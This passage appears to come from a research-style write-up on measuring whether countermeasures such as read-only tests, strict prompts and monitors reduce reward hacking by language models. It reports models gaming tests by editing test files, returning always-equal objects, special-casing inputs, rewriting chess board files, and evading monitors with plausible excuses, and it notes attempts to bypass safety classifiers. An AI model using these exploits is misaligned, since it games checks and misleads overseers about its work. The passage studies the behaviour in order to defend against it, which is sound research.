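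These two models hack slightly more often on harder tasks, but still too rarely for a cheap test. Detecting a countermeasure that halves a hacking rate of 1.8% would take about 2,600 rollouts per condition. Thaman estimates that a rollout costs $5 to $50, so the two conditions together would cost roughly $26,000 to $260,000. For o3, which hacked in 19.6% of the harder tasks, about 200 rollouts per condition would be enough to detect a halving.

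### Similar hack rates, different exploits

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested countermeasures on impossible tasks, including 103 programming-contest problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but the differences between the tested models are still instructive.

On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 hacked in 54% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. The prompt told the models not to change the tests, but the Claude models did in more than 79% of their hacks. GPT-5 used four methods, each in more than 14% of its hacks: changing the tests, returning objects that counted as equal to anything, writing special cases for the test inputs, and keeping a record of earlier calls so that the same input could produce different answers.

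Making the tests read-only blocks only the first method. If the models had not switched methods, this would have removed more than 79% of Claude Opus 4.1's hacks and less than 58% of GPT-5's. Zhong and colleagues found read-only tests particularly effective for models like Opus 4.1. A researcher who tested only Opus 4.1 would have overestimated how well read-only tests work against GPT-5, even though the two models hacked about equally often.

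GPT-4.1 would have been a poor choice for this test because it produced only 13 hacks on the same tasks across two agent set-ups, a rate of about 2% if each set-up covered all 349 tasks.

Hiding the tests lowered the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* adds that most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to satisfy unexpected tests. If so, most of those passes were not deliberate hacking.

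The effect of stricter prompts differed between models and between tasks. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to write code just to get past it. On the contest problems, it lowered GPT-5's hack rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the repair tasks, a similar change of prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. All these rates started high, so the small drops on the repair tasks show that the prompt worked less well there, and were not floor effects.

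Zhong and colleagues also let models end a repair task by asking for human help. GPT-5's hack rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Similarly, when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models give up on impossible tasks, hacking fell sharply in the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed about the same or rose slightly in the others. A study of OpenAI models alone would have made this countermeasure look more general than it is.

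### Instructions not to cheat

In 2025, the research organisation Palisade Research had models play chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them to beat. The models could reach the game's files, so they could cheat by changing the position on the board or replacing their opponent. Other researchers repeated the experiment with one extra sentence in the prompt. These are the shares of games in which the model tried to hack, whether or not it succeeded:

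| Model | No extra sentence | Don't cheat | Don't modify the board | Win at all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72% | 12% | 25% | 76% |
| o1-preview | 16% | 0% | 4% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction not to cheat lowered the hacking rate by 60 percentage points for o3 and 16 for o1-preview. The relative reduction was larger for o1-preview, at 100% compared with 83% for o3, but this is weak evidence that the instruction works better on o1-preview. If it had also removed 83% of o1-preview's hacking, the remaining rate would have been about 2.7%, and a sample of 50 games would contain no hacking attempts about a quarter of the time.

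The experiment gives no information about the instruction's effect on the Claude models, because they never tried to hack without it. Only one of the three tried to hack even when asked to win at all costs.

The count of attempts may also overstate the benefit for o3. When o3 tried to hack despite being told not to cheat, it acted more decisively and succeeded more often than when it tried despite being told not to modify the board. Successful hacks may therefore have fallen by less than 83%.

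The same sentence had much less effect on another task, which asked models to plan how to speed up a program that trains a language model. o3 proposed a hack in 98% of ordinary runs and in almost all runs when told not to cheat. Testing an instruction on one task is therefore not enough to establish how well it works, even for a single model.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested more specific instructions, which named the exploit to avoid in each of their eight settings. Hacking fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely hacked. The instructions may not work on Sonnet 3.7, or there may just have been little hacking to prevent. Across the other models, the instructions nearly eliminated invalid sales but reduced hacking on the coding tasks only modestly.

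Some figures of this kind are available for 2026 models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hack rates on impossible tasks with and without an instruction not to hack. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

| Impossible tasks | Model | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
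| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

On the coding tasks, the instruction reduced Mythos Preview's hacking by 47% and Opus 4.6's by 17%. On the computer-use tasks, where the model operates a graphical interface, hacking fell by 71% in Mythos Preview and rose by about a third in Opus 4.6. All four hacking rates without the instruction were high enough to show a reduction, so the instruction may really have worked better on Mythos Preview.

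All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 runs. With samples that small, neither reduction on the coding tasks would be statistically significant.

System cards do not report such figures consistently from model to model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists reward hacking among the subjects of its alignment assessment, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section with that heading. The Opus 5 card does report that in internal use, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. These behaviours differ from hacking a grader, but a rate that low would leave almost no room to measure whether an instruction reduces them. By contrast, in Roth and colleagues' tests with planted solution files, Claude Opus 5 hacked in 30.7%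 of the runs that included no warning.

### What a weak model can still show

A test on a weak model gives evidence about the exploits that the model used. In the invented example, making the test file read-only stopped exploit A in both models. The weak model's result was therefore a good guide to the effect on exploit A in the strong model, and was misleading only about the total effect.

How far a result carries over to stronger models also depends on how the countermeasure works. File permissions stop any model that can't get around them. A penalty depends on a detector, which may miss a stronger model's more complicated hacks. Zhong and colleagues' language model monitors caught 86 to 89% of hacks on contest problems but only 42 to 65% on repair tasks. Some of the missed hacks came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older code. A penalty that works on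 a small model's one-line exploits could therefore fail on hacks like these.

Instructions depend on the model understanding and following them, so they may work better on a stronger model. GPT-5 responded more to the strictest prompt on the contest problems than o3 did, and Mythos Preview seems to have responded more than Opus 4.6. Neither comparison isolates the effect of strength, since the models also differ in training. Still, an instruction's failure on a weak model is not a good reason to abandon it.

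Other faults are more likely to carry over to stronger models. If a weak model can still rewrite a supposedly read-only test file, a stronger model probably can too. Some faults appear even when the model never hacks. For example, researchers can measure how much hiding the tests harms honest work by running ordinary tasks with the tests visible and with them hidden, and they can count how often a detector flags honest solutions. Finding these problems takes less compute on a small model than on a large one, although the amount of harm may differ between the two.

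Strong models are also difficult to test, because a finished model has usually been through countermeasures already. Its developers may have closed loopholes or penalised hacks during training, so a low hack rate before the new countermeasure is added may be the result of the old ones. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how Anthropic trained a model in the class of its Claude Opus series on many production environments that were vulnerable to hacks. The aim was to approximate a real training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect hacking, and the model learned to hack. Repeating such a run with one countermeasure added would test that countermeasure on a strong model whose hack rate has room to fall, but this requires the computing power and training environments of a large developer.
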